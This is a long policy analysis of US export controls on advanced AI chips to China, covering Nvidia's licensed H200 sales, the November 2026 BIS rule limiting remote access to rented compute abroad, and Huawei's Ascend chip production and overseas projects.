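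That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters. At $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the revenue covers all licensed Hopper products, so the number of H200s could be even lower. Nvidia may have sold most of the stockpile between May and July, or not yet counted it as revenue. The estimate of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, could also be too high. The deliveries of 10,000 chips fit the revenue much better.

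On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The January licensing policy could therefore remain in place without bringing Chinese companies any more chips.

Prices show how badly Chinese buyers want H200s. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of the chips, according to CNA, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server.

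Chinese companies have also ordered weaker American chips in much larger numbers. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The card complies with export controls, so its sale doesn't depend on the H200 policy. The headquarters test applies only to controlled chips, so if the card needs no licence at all, Alibaba could install it in Singapore as well as in Hangzhou. These orders could then do more for its foreign services than the H200s. However, the cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing could restrict these imports too.

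### Can Washington enforce the conditions?

McGuire argues that the Commerce Department would find it difficult or impossible to prove that an exporter knowingly made a false certification.

For example, Nvidia must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order, but the H200 needs the same TSMC production process as the newer Blackwell chips, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. CNAS reports that SK Hynix, which has about 60 percent of the market for that memory, had sold its whole output through 2026. McGuire thought that a faithful reading of the rule would block most or all exports. Washington still approved ten buyers, which suggests that it read the rule more loosely, unless Nvidia could show that it had chips to spare.

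The promises about customers are even harder to check. The US Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, yet the rule relies on buyers like Tencent to prevent the military from using their chips. CNAS says that Chinese law requires companies to assist military and security organisations. IAPS doubts that BIS could detect a forbidden transfer of model weights between computers in China.

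IAPS also thinks the threat of refusing future sales would deter nobody, because a buyer could get hundreds of thousands of chips in one purchase. That argument is weaker now, because a company that has received 10,000 chips and wants many more could lose future sales if Nvidia resumed shipments.

BIS could more easily check where a chip is than who uses it. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is operating in, according to Tang and Tran. Early versions of such location checks are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, but that is enough to distinguish Hangzhou from Singapore, which is more than 2,000 miles away. But the software seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, so it wouldn't currently help with the H200.

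The weak checks on remote users matter less for foreign sales than McGuire's criticism might suggest. The rules allow Alibaba to serve an Indonesian retailer, so it would have no reason to hide that customer. Even if perfect enforcement kept the Chinese military from using the chips in Hangzhou, Alibaba could still use them to sell AI answers to customers abroad.

### The administration's case

Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controls should change as technology does, and that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The cap and the supply conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's.

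Another aim, according to Brookings, is to keep Chinese companies behind by letting them buy good but not the best Nvidia chips, which would give them less reason to develop their own. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors.

This argument depends on Chinese companies being free to choose. Brookings said in June that the American share of China's AI chip market was zero and would not recover. Sales since then and the prices buyers will pay show that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. But Beijing decides how many they get, and it has let in enough to ease the shortage but not enough to replace Chinese chips. Tang and Tran raised this possibility in February, writing that China might use the H200 temporarily until its own chip production grew.

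## May Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries?

Until November 2026, lawyers generally thought that a Chinese company could rent any number of Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia, as long as a non-Chinese company owned them. Since 19 November, the data centre has needed a BIS licence to give Chinese companies access to more computing power than 757 Nvidia H100s provide. BIS also claims that some of the earlier renting was already illegal, but several law firms question this.

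### What did Alibaba and ByteDance rent?

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their Qwen and Doubao models at least partly on Nvidia chips leased from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Operators in Singapore said demand from Chinese companies had grown since April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Trade patterns fit this account. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

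ByteDance's deal with Aolani, a Malaysian cloud operator, shows how large these arrangements could be. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) reports that ByteDance was to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Blackwell model, in 500 racks of 72 chips each. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani had previously owned about $100 million of hardware. Nvidia said that it had no objection and that the deal complied with US export controls. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice the H100's, so the whole cluster would have:

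36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP ≈ 1.3 billion TPP

That is as much as 82,000 H200s, or about eight times the 10,000 H200s that several large internet companies each received in China.

Most of what is known about rented capacity concerns training. Tom's Hardware describes Alibaba and ByteDance training models abroad, then running the finished models in China on Chinese chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, gave a similar account in 2026. Training can happen far from a model's users, so companies can do it on rented clusters abroad. But private data from Chinese users can't leave China, so companies have to do any fine-tuning on it there.

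Running the models in China makes sense for customers there, but a chip in Malaysia is closer to the Indonesian retailer, and shoppers' messages would not have to enter China. The same chips could train a model one month and answer requests the next. It is unclear how ByteDance meant to divide the Aolani chips between training, TikTok and BytePlus's cloud customers. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia was allowed to sell them to China, according to a South China Morning Post article that TechRepublic cites. The newspaper linked the plan to demand from ByteDance's video apps, cloud business and language models.

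### Why did BIS leave renting alone?

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technical knowledge. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, because the chips stay in the data centre and the customer gets only the results. BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It likewise did not count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, provided they couldn't download the program.

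The 2023 headquarters test did not clearly change this. It required a licence for a chip exported "for" a Chinese company, whatever its destination. But National Law Review points out that the rule didn't expressly cover a Singaporean company that bought chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese one.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the spread of AI chips much more broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licensing system that divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce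 Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). ByteDance's planned cluster would have exceeded Malaysia's default allocation by almost two-thirds.

The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models, but only closed ones, so it would not have affected Qwen's published weights. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

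Members of Congress proposed a narrower measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips as it controls exports. BIS lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House Select Committee also supported it, and said that restrictions on cloud access did not exist. The bill had some support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule.

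### What does the remote-access rule require?

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS accepts comments until January. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

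The rule mainly regulates the chips, and so regulates rental contracts indirectly. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule uses the headquarters test to identify Chinese companies, and it counts companies from Macau as Chinese. It treats companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes the same way.

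The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, however large the data centre is. An operator with 20,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to Alibaba without reaching the limit. But it can't avoid the limit by spreading Alibaba's chips over several linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as one. A digital connection is enough to link them.

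It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing power it rents to different Chinese companies. If Alibaba and Tencent each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has access to 7.9 million TPP, and together they have access to 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power for each group of related customers. Those records would matter most if BIS counted Alibaba and Tencent separately.

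### Customers of customers

The limit covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and "for" extends it beyond direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that uses the computing power to do one of the following:

- train AI models for a Chinese company
- take part in training them
- provide AI models to a Chinese company

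A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by having a Singaporean company rent the chips and train the model on its behalf.

To show that it didn't know of such use, an exporter such as Nvidia or a server maker has to find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

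Some lawyers read the rule more broadly than its basic definition because of the ownership checks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as covering companies that Chinese people or companies own or control, as well as those with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight likewise thinks BIS may consider control as well as ownership when it identifies an ultimate parent. Many companies' status could depend on this. For example, a Singaporean start-up whose largest investor is Tencent might have no Chinese parent but still give Tencent considerable influence over its decisions.

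If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to Alibaba, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though the chips haven't moved. The operator must get a licence for the transfer, whether or not it took part in the original export. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

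### The exception for recommendations

The rule exempts computing power that a Chinese company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the next video on TikTok. The exporter must report the Chinese company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out.

The exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, sound, video or software, or that contains a model made to do so. Under the exception, a Chinese cloud company could use the chips to recommend shoes to the Indonesian retailer's shoppers, but not to answer their questions about refunds. ByteDance could also use the chips for TikTok's recommendations, as long as it kept them separate from the ones running its Doubao models.

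But even this exception may be temporary for existing services. According to BIS's introduction to the rule, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten notes that this conflicts with the exception in the rule itself, and advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Existing contracts and new shipments

Data centres that already gave Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP. BIS says an operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

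If Aolani has installed ByteDance's cluster as planned, the cluster's 1.3 billion TPP would put it at 108 times the limit. Five of the 500 racks would be enough to exceed the limit. The threat of losing future shipments would matter less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants, but few cloud companies could keep their customers for long without newer chips.

Exporters now need a licence to send controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the operator receiving them has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries unacceptably high. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon can therefore import chips for a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, but an Indonesian cloud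 company can't. Amazon would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, because American operators aren't exempt from the limit.

BIS will review these applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces export controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight includes the United Arab Emirates among the countries that face a new licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved recipients. BIS's summary of the requirement names only the other five countries.

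### The 50 percent test

BIS also reinterpreted the headquarters test in the introduction to the new rule. Under its reading, a chip exported since 2023 was "for" a Chinese company if that company bought it, even indirectly, or remotely used more than 50 percent of the data centre's total computing power. BIS says the test has always had this meaning and encourages companies that broke it to report themselves.

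This reading has no minimum size. If Alibaba rents 120 of the 200 H100s in a small data centre, it uses only 1.9 million TPP but 60 percent of the capacity. BIS would therefore expect a licence for exports to that data centre, even though Alibaba is far below the new limit. BIS normally reviews applications under the headquarters test with a presumption of denial, but reviews those under the new rule case by case. So Alibaba could find it harder to rent most of a small data centre than to rent more chips in a huge one.

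Lawyers have good reason to doubt that the test always worked this way. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review describes the interpretation as retroactive. Wiley concludes that US controls did not bar remote access before the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the older rules "arguably did not prevent" it.

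The events of 2025 and 2026 also count against BIS's reading. If renting more than half of a data centre had clearly required a licence, Nvidia would have had little reason to call the Aolani deal compliant, and a congressional committee critical of China would probably not have called cloud restrictions non-existent. The word "for" gives BIS's reading some support, since an exporter can send a chip to one company for the benefit of another. However, until November 2026 companies had little way of knowing that BIS would set the threshold at 50 percent.

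### How much can a provider do with 12 million TPP?

National Law Review calculated how many chips of each type would exceed the limit. The table shows the largest number that would stay below it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Largest number below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
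| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 |

The limit is lower than the exemption for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule, which let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. It is too low for training today's largest models in a reasonable time, but a provider can serve many customers with 757 chips. At the speeds DeepSeek reported in 2025, 10,000 chips that are busy half the time could handle about 725 million customer-service conversations a day. For 757 chips, that gives:

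757 ÷ 10,000 × 725 million ≈ 55 million conversations a day

That would be enough for about 16,000 retailers with 100,000 conversations a month each, or for about 55,000 programmers with busy AI agents. By comparison, DeepSeek needed an estimated 650 to 2,000 such chips to handle its newest Flash model's OpenRouter traffic on 27 November.

A provider could serve several times more customers by choosing newer chips. In SemiAnalysis' test, tokens from DeepSeek's R1 cost about seven times as much on H100s as on linked Blackwells. If a Blackwell costs at least as much to run per hour as an H100, it must therefore produce at least seven times as many tokens in that time, although its TPP is only 2.3 times as high. Four GB200 racks contain 288 Blackwells and stay below the limit:

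288 × 7.2 ≈ 2,070

They would do the work of at least 2,000 H100s on that task. BIS's limit therefore restricts the service much less if the provider can rent the latest racks.

BIS's measure also fits rented chips better than models sold by the token. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s, the operator can add up their TPP. But if the company buys answers from a model that runs on 5,000 shared chips, it uses a small part of many machines for a fraction of a second. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need a reliable way of measuring computing power across all their customers. One could count the average number of chips each customer keeps busy, or all the chips it can use. The second method would put many more services over the limit.

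### An Indonesian customer and a Malaysian data centre

If Alibaba Cloud rents chips from a Malaysian operator to run Qwen for the Indonesian retailer and other local firms, the customers' nationality doesn't exempt the rental from the rule, because Alibaba is Chinese and has access to the chips.

If Alibaba rents 600 H100s in a data centre with 2,000, it has access to 9.5 million TPP and uses 30 percent of the centre's chips. Neither the new limit nor the 50 percent test would stop this, provided the operator doesn't have to count other Chinese customers too. If Alibaba rents 1,000, the operator needs a licence. The operator also needs one for any new controlled chips it imports, unless its ultimate parent is American.

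Alibaba might try to rent 600 chips from each of five unrelated operators. Taken literally, the rule counts access at one data centre or across linked ones, so five separate sites could each stay below the limit. Inference is easier to divide than training. One site could serve customers in Indonesia and another customers in Thailand, because their chips would not need to work on the same request. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange results constantly, which would link the sites.

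But Alibaba Cloud would lose some of the advantage of a large cloud. Its "global" deployment scope sends requests to whichever site has capacity, which looks much like the balancing of work in BIS's definition of linked data centres. To stay under the limit, Alibaba would probably have to keep the sites separate, even when chips sit idle at one while customers wait at another. BIS could also notify individual companies that they need a licence, so it could respond if Alibaba built up a large service in small pieces.

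The rule covers only controlled chips and equipment. If the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies ordered from Nvidia need no export licence, they would not count towards the limit, and Alibaba would have another option.

### A Singaporean company that hosts Qwen

The limit doesn't apply to a Singaporean company that downloads Qwen, runs it on rented American chips and sells answers to local customers. The company uses a Chinese model but doesn't provide computing power to Alibaba, and the rule doesn't restrict models by their developer's nationality.

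The company would still have to show its data centre's operator that it has no Chinese parent. A data centre in Singapore also needs licences for new chips unless it qualifies for the American exemption. These requirements would raise costs as much for a company hosting Meta's Llama as for one hosting Qwen.

The company could have a problem if many of its customers are Chinese, because BIS counts computing power that a non-Chinese company uses to provide AI models to Chinese ones. A few Chinese carmakers in Singapore would be unlikely to use 12 million TPP, but the company might reach that limit if it sold Qwen mainly to large Chinese internet companies. It would have to find out who owns its business customers, which it might not otherwise ask.

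This case matters more than the others for users of open models. If the rule makes Alibaba's service in Southeast Asia slower or more expensive, the Indonesian retailer can buy the same Qwen model from a Singaporean or American host.

### A foreign host with a contract from a Chinese developer

Moonshot could offer its Kimi models abroad through a host in Europe under two kinds of contract, and the rule would probably treat them differently.

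If Moonshot sells the service under its own name and pays the host to run it, the host is providing computing power to Moonshot, so the limit applies even if every customer is German. Without a licence, Moonshot could use at most 757 H100s or four GB200 racks there.

If the host sells K3 under its own name and pays Moonshot a licence fee, it uses the chips for its own customers, and Moonshot gets no access to the chips. None of the examples in BIS's explanation of "for" covers such a fee, so this arrangement seems to fall outside the limit. BIS could argue that a host which gives Moonshot most of its revenue is working for Moonshot, though that would stretch the wording considerably.

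The rule could still apply to a host whose licence contract included work on the model. For example, a host that fine-tuned K3 on German conversations and sent the improved weights back to Moonshot would be training a model for a Chinese company. Even testing an unreleased model might count as taking part in its training if the results changed how Moonshot trained it.

In DeepSeek's search for hosts with 2,000 chips, the contract would determine whether a host needs a licence. A foreign company could run that many H100s for its own customers without being subject to the limit, but it would need a licence if DeepSeek rented the chips and sold the answers itself.

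### A Chinese company that rents inside the United States

The rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, according to National Law Review. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in an American data centre has not left the United States. BIS also refers to "foreign" data centres when describing the checks exporters must carry out.

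National Law Review's reading, which excludes data centres in the United States, is more convincing because it follows the wording of the licence requirement. Some law firms' summaries describe a rule for data centres "anywhere in the world", which seems to include American ones. The House Select Committee had recommended both conditions on exported chips and separate restrictions for cloud providers in the United States, but BIS adopted only the conditions on exported chips.

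So Moonshot could be free to rent 5,000 H100s from an American cloud in Virginia but not in Malaysia, which would be odd for a rule meant to keep American computing power from Chinese developers. One reason to treat the two differently is that US authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily, but the rule would not require any inspection. Congress or BIS could close the gap later. American clouds may also turn away large Chinese customers they could legally serve, to avoid political trouble.

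### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

BIS calls the limit a "logical extension" of existing controls. It already required a licence to send chips to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad, and the company could train the same model on rented chips. On this view, the rule restricts how exported goods are used, as BIS rules have long done.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, but BIS had advised that a computing service was not an export. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. The House Select Committee asked Congress to direct BIS to require licences for cloud access, and wrote that the Remote Access Security Act would "simplify" such restrictions, which suggests that it thought BIS could impose at least some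 of them without new powers.

BIS can probably most easily justify setting conditions for new chip exports. The licence requirement is harder to justify for chips that have been in Malaysia for two years, where the only change is a new remote user. WilmerHale also points out that BIS doesn't say which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

But a successful challenge might not restore the old rental market. BIS would still decide on licences for new chips in Malaysia, and it could use that power to discourage operators from renting to Chinese companies. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply with a rule even if it thinks a court would reject part of it.

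### Responses up to December 2026

Alibaba and Tencent both expect the rule to disrupt their plans. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help BIS find missing chips but would not show who uses the chips remotely.

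The US government was also looking at individual Nvidia customers. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the government wanted to put one of them, Megaspeed, on a trade blacklist. BIS now also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter controls on chips.

By early December, the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, and existing services still had until February to obtain licences. BIS reviews applications case by case, so operators have little idea which ones it will approve. It could allow chips for customer service in Jakarta and refuse them for training, since its stated aim is mainly to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. But the rule also covers running those models, and an operator may find it hard to prove that Alibaba won't use the chips it rents for training at night.

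Operators may become more cautious than the law requires. Katten recommends contracts that ban use by Chinese companies and resale to them, and that let operators audit customers and end their service. An operator that followed this advice would turn Alibaba away even if Alibaba wanted to rent only 50 chips. Katten also advises lenders to check for export-control risks before they finance a data centre.

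## Can Chinese-made chips support services abroad?

DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek already sells foreign customers access to its models over the internet, so the chips in Inner Mongolia could serve the Indonesian retailer from China. Data centres abroad that run on Chinese chips are much rarer, and Huawei says it can't make enough chips even for buyers in China.

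### How many chips do Chinese companies make?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. It doesn't publish production figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) sets out two cases. The median case starts from the high end of public estimates for 2025, and the high case doubles it.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
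| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Huawei's 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, even have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than its older 910C. McGuire puts the 910C at about 80 percent of the H200's TPP, or roughly 12,700. A 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. The median case for 2026 assumes equal numbers of both:

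500,000 × 12,700 + 500,000 × 8,000 ≈ 10.3 billion TPP

That equals about 650,000 H200s on paper. The estimates used in the debate over H200 exports put China's output for the year closer to 400,000, perhaps partly because Chinese chips perform below their specifications in real use.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. McGuire rates its best chip at 80 percent of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, so these sales would add about 12 percent to Huawei's total. Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips. But a full count would also include American chips from Google and AMD, and McGuire expects it would show an even larger American lead.

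Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture. Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 of one model, the 950PR, in 2026, while McGuire's median case is only 500,000 chips for the whole 950 series. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the 950PR, has been trying to increase its most advanced production capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month.

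McGuire assumes SMIC will struggle to improve on its current technology. The optimistic figures depend on SMIC expanding on schedule, getting more working chips from each wafer and finding enough memory for them.

Optimists also judge Chinese chips by whether they meet commercial needs rather than by how they compare with Nvidia's. Brookings, drawing on the analyst Paul Triolo, argues that domestic chips can meet Chinese companies' needs. McGuire's estimates don't refute this, because Huawei could produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and still have enough for customer service in Jakarta. But the shortages that Alibaba and Moonshot have described suggest that Triolo is too optimistic about 2026.

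### What limits output?

SMIC makes the 950PR without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The United States and its allies keep these machines out of China. SMIC gets far fewer usable chips from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC does with comparable technology.

Huawei avoided this problem for a time. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two. Huawei may have used this stock for many of its recent chips, in which case Huawei's past output overstates what SMIC can make. Chinese designers will find this harder to repeat because the American measures of November 2026 also ban them from using foreign factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech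 ambitions*.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the memory. Those dies would be enough for 750,000 910Cs, so the shortage would have cut output by more than half.

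Huawei now designs its own memory for the 950 series, but it has released few details about production. It recently raised the price of the 950DT, the model with faster memory, by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce.

### Why do these chips suit inference better than training?

Huawei says communication between machines can take up more than 40 percent of training time in conventional server systems, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. A company training on weaker chips needs more of them, which means more communication and more parts that can fail.

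Inference avoids most of this because separate groups of chips can serve different customers. Twice as many chips at half the speed can therefore handle about the same traffic, as long as each group has enough memory to hold the model. Eight 950DTs have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, about twice what DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash takes up.

Memory speed also matters more in inference. To generate one output token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, about 16 gigabytes for V4.1-Flash. The table uses specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, except for the H200's computing speed. The last column shows how long one chip would take to read 16 gigabytes.

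| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth per second | Time to read 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB | 3.3 milliseconds |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 144 GB | 4.0 TB | 4.0 milliseconds |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 128 GB | 1.6 TB | 10.0 milliseconds |

The 950DT has only half the H200's computing speed but over 80 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it comes much closer to the H200 in generating answers than its TPP implies. This comparison somewhat overstates the performance of Huawei's chip, because computing speed matters more when a busy host answers many users at once. The 950PR is better suited to processing customers' input, which takes more calculation for each byte read. A host could use the 950PR to process input and the 950DT to generate answers.

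Software is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Developers wrote most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and had to adapt them to run on other chips. In early 2025, the Chinese host SiliconFlow got DeepSeek's R1 working on Ascend chips a couple of weeks after the model's release, according to Hugging Face. That autumn, DeepSeek released a model that ran on Ascend and Cambricon chips from the first day. DeepSeek had also chosen a number format with future Chinese chips in mind and written some of its code in TileLang, a programming language designed for chips from different makers.

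Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek on V4 before its release in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access for this work but gave none to Nvidia or AMD. Because V4's weights are open, a foreign host with Ascend chips could benefit from the same preparation, but it would still need engineers who know Huawei's software. Huawei counts only about 5,200 developers a month who write software for Ascend, and most are presumably in China.

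Chinese companies have trained some models on domestic chips. Baidu, for instance, used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue a model's training. But leading developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027. Until they do, even a service that runs entirely on Huawei chips will usually depend on Nvidia chips to train its next model.

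### Speed and cost

DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire. That is lower than the 910C's TPP would suggest, and DeepSeek has practical experience with both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. But the 910C is an older chip, and there seems to be no independent test of a current model, such as V4.1-Flash, on both the Ascend 950 series and Nvidia hardware. Nobody outside these companies can therefore say with much confidence what a million tokens cost on a 950DT.

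The 910C also lacks built-in support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, the compact formats that many new models use. A host has to convert such a model to another format, which can take more memory or reduce accuracy. The 950PR supports the 8-bit format.

Huawei's sales forecast gives a rough idea of what the newer chips cost. In May 2026, Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors that year. If it earned all of this from 750,000 950PRs, the average price would be $16,000, or $2.00 per unit of TPP. An H200 at $30,000 costs $1.89 per unit. The actual price of a 950PR is probably different, because the forecast also includes other models and Huawei has raised some prices since.

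Sellers in mainland China were asking over $110,000 per H200 as part of a server, so a Chinese buyer would do well to choose Huawei. A hosting company in Frankfurt, however, can buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which produced tokens several times more cheaply than older Nvidia chips in SemiAnalysis' test. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which uses a lot of electricity and makes its systems less competitive wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD.

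### Where are Chinese chips running abroad?

McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated any large AI cluster outside China. Since then, Huawei has pursued several foreign projects, but most of the public evidence concerns bids and plans.

Xu told reporters in September 2026 that Huawei supplies some countries where demand is particularly strong, though only in small volumes. He didn't name the countries. The projects with published details are less advanced:

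- Malaysia was considering Huawei's 910C for a government cloud with a budget of 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. It had not yet bought any.
- In Egypt, Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips, and the US State Department was assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, as Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reported in August.
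- In Latin America, Huawei was only considering a deployment, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

Malaysia's purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. But on 18 November Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump announced that their countries would cooperate on the same project, with $50 million in American support, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. Malaysia kept the right to decide what to buy. The American money covers only about a tenth of the budget, but Washington has more influence than that suggests because Malaysia also needs American licences for Nvidia chips.

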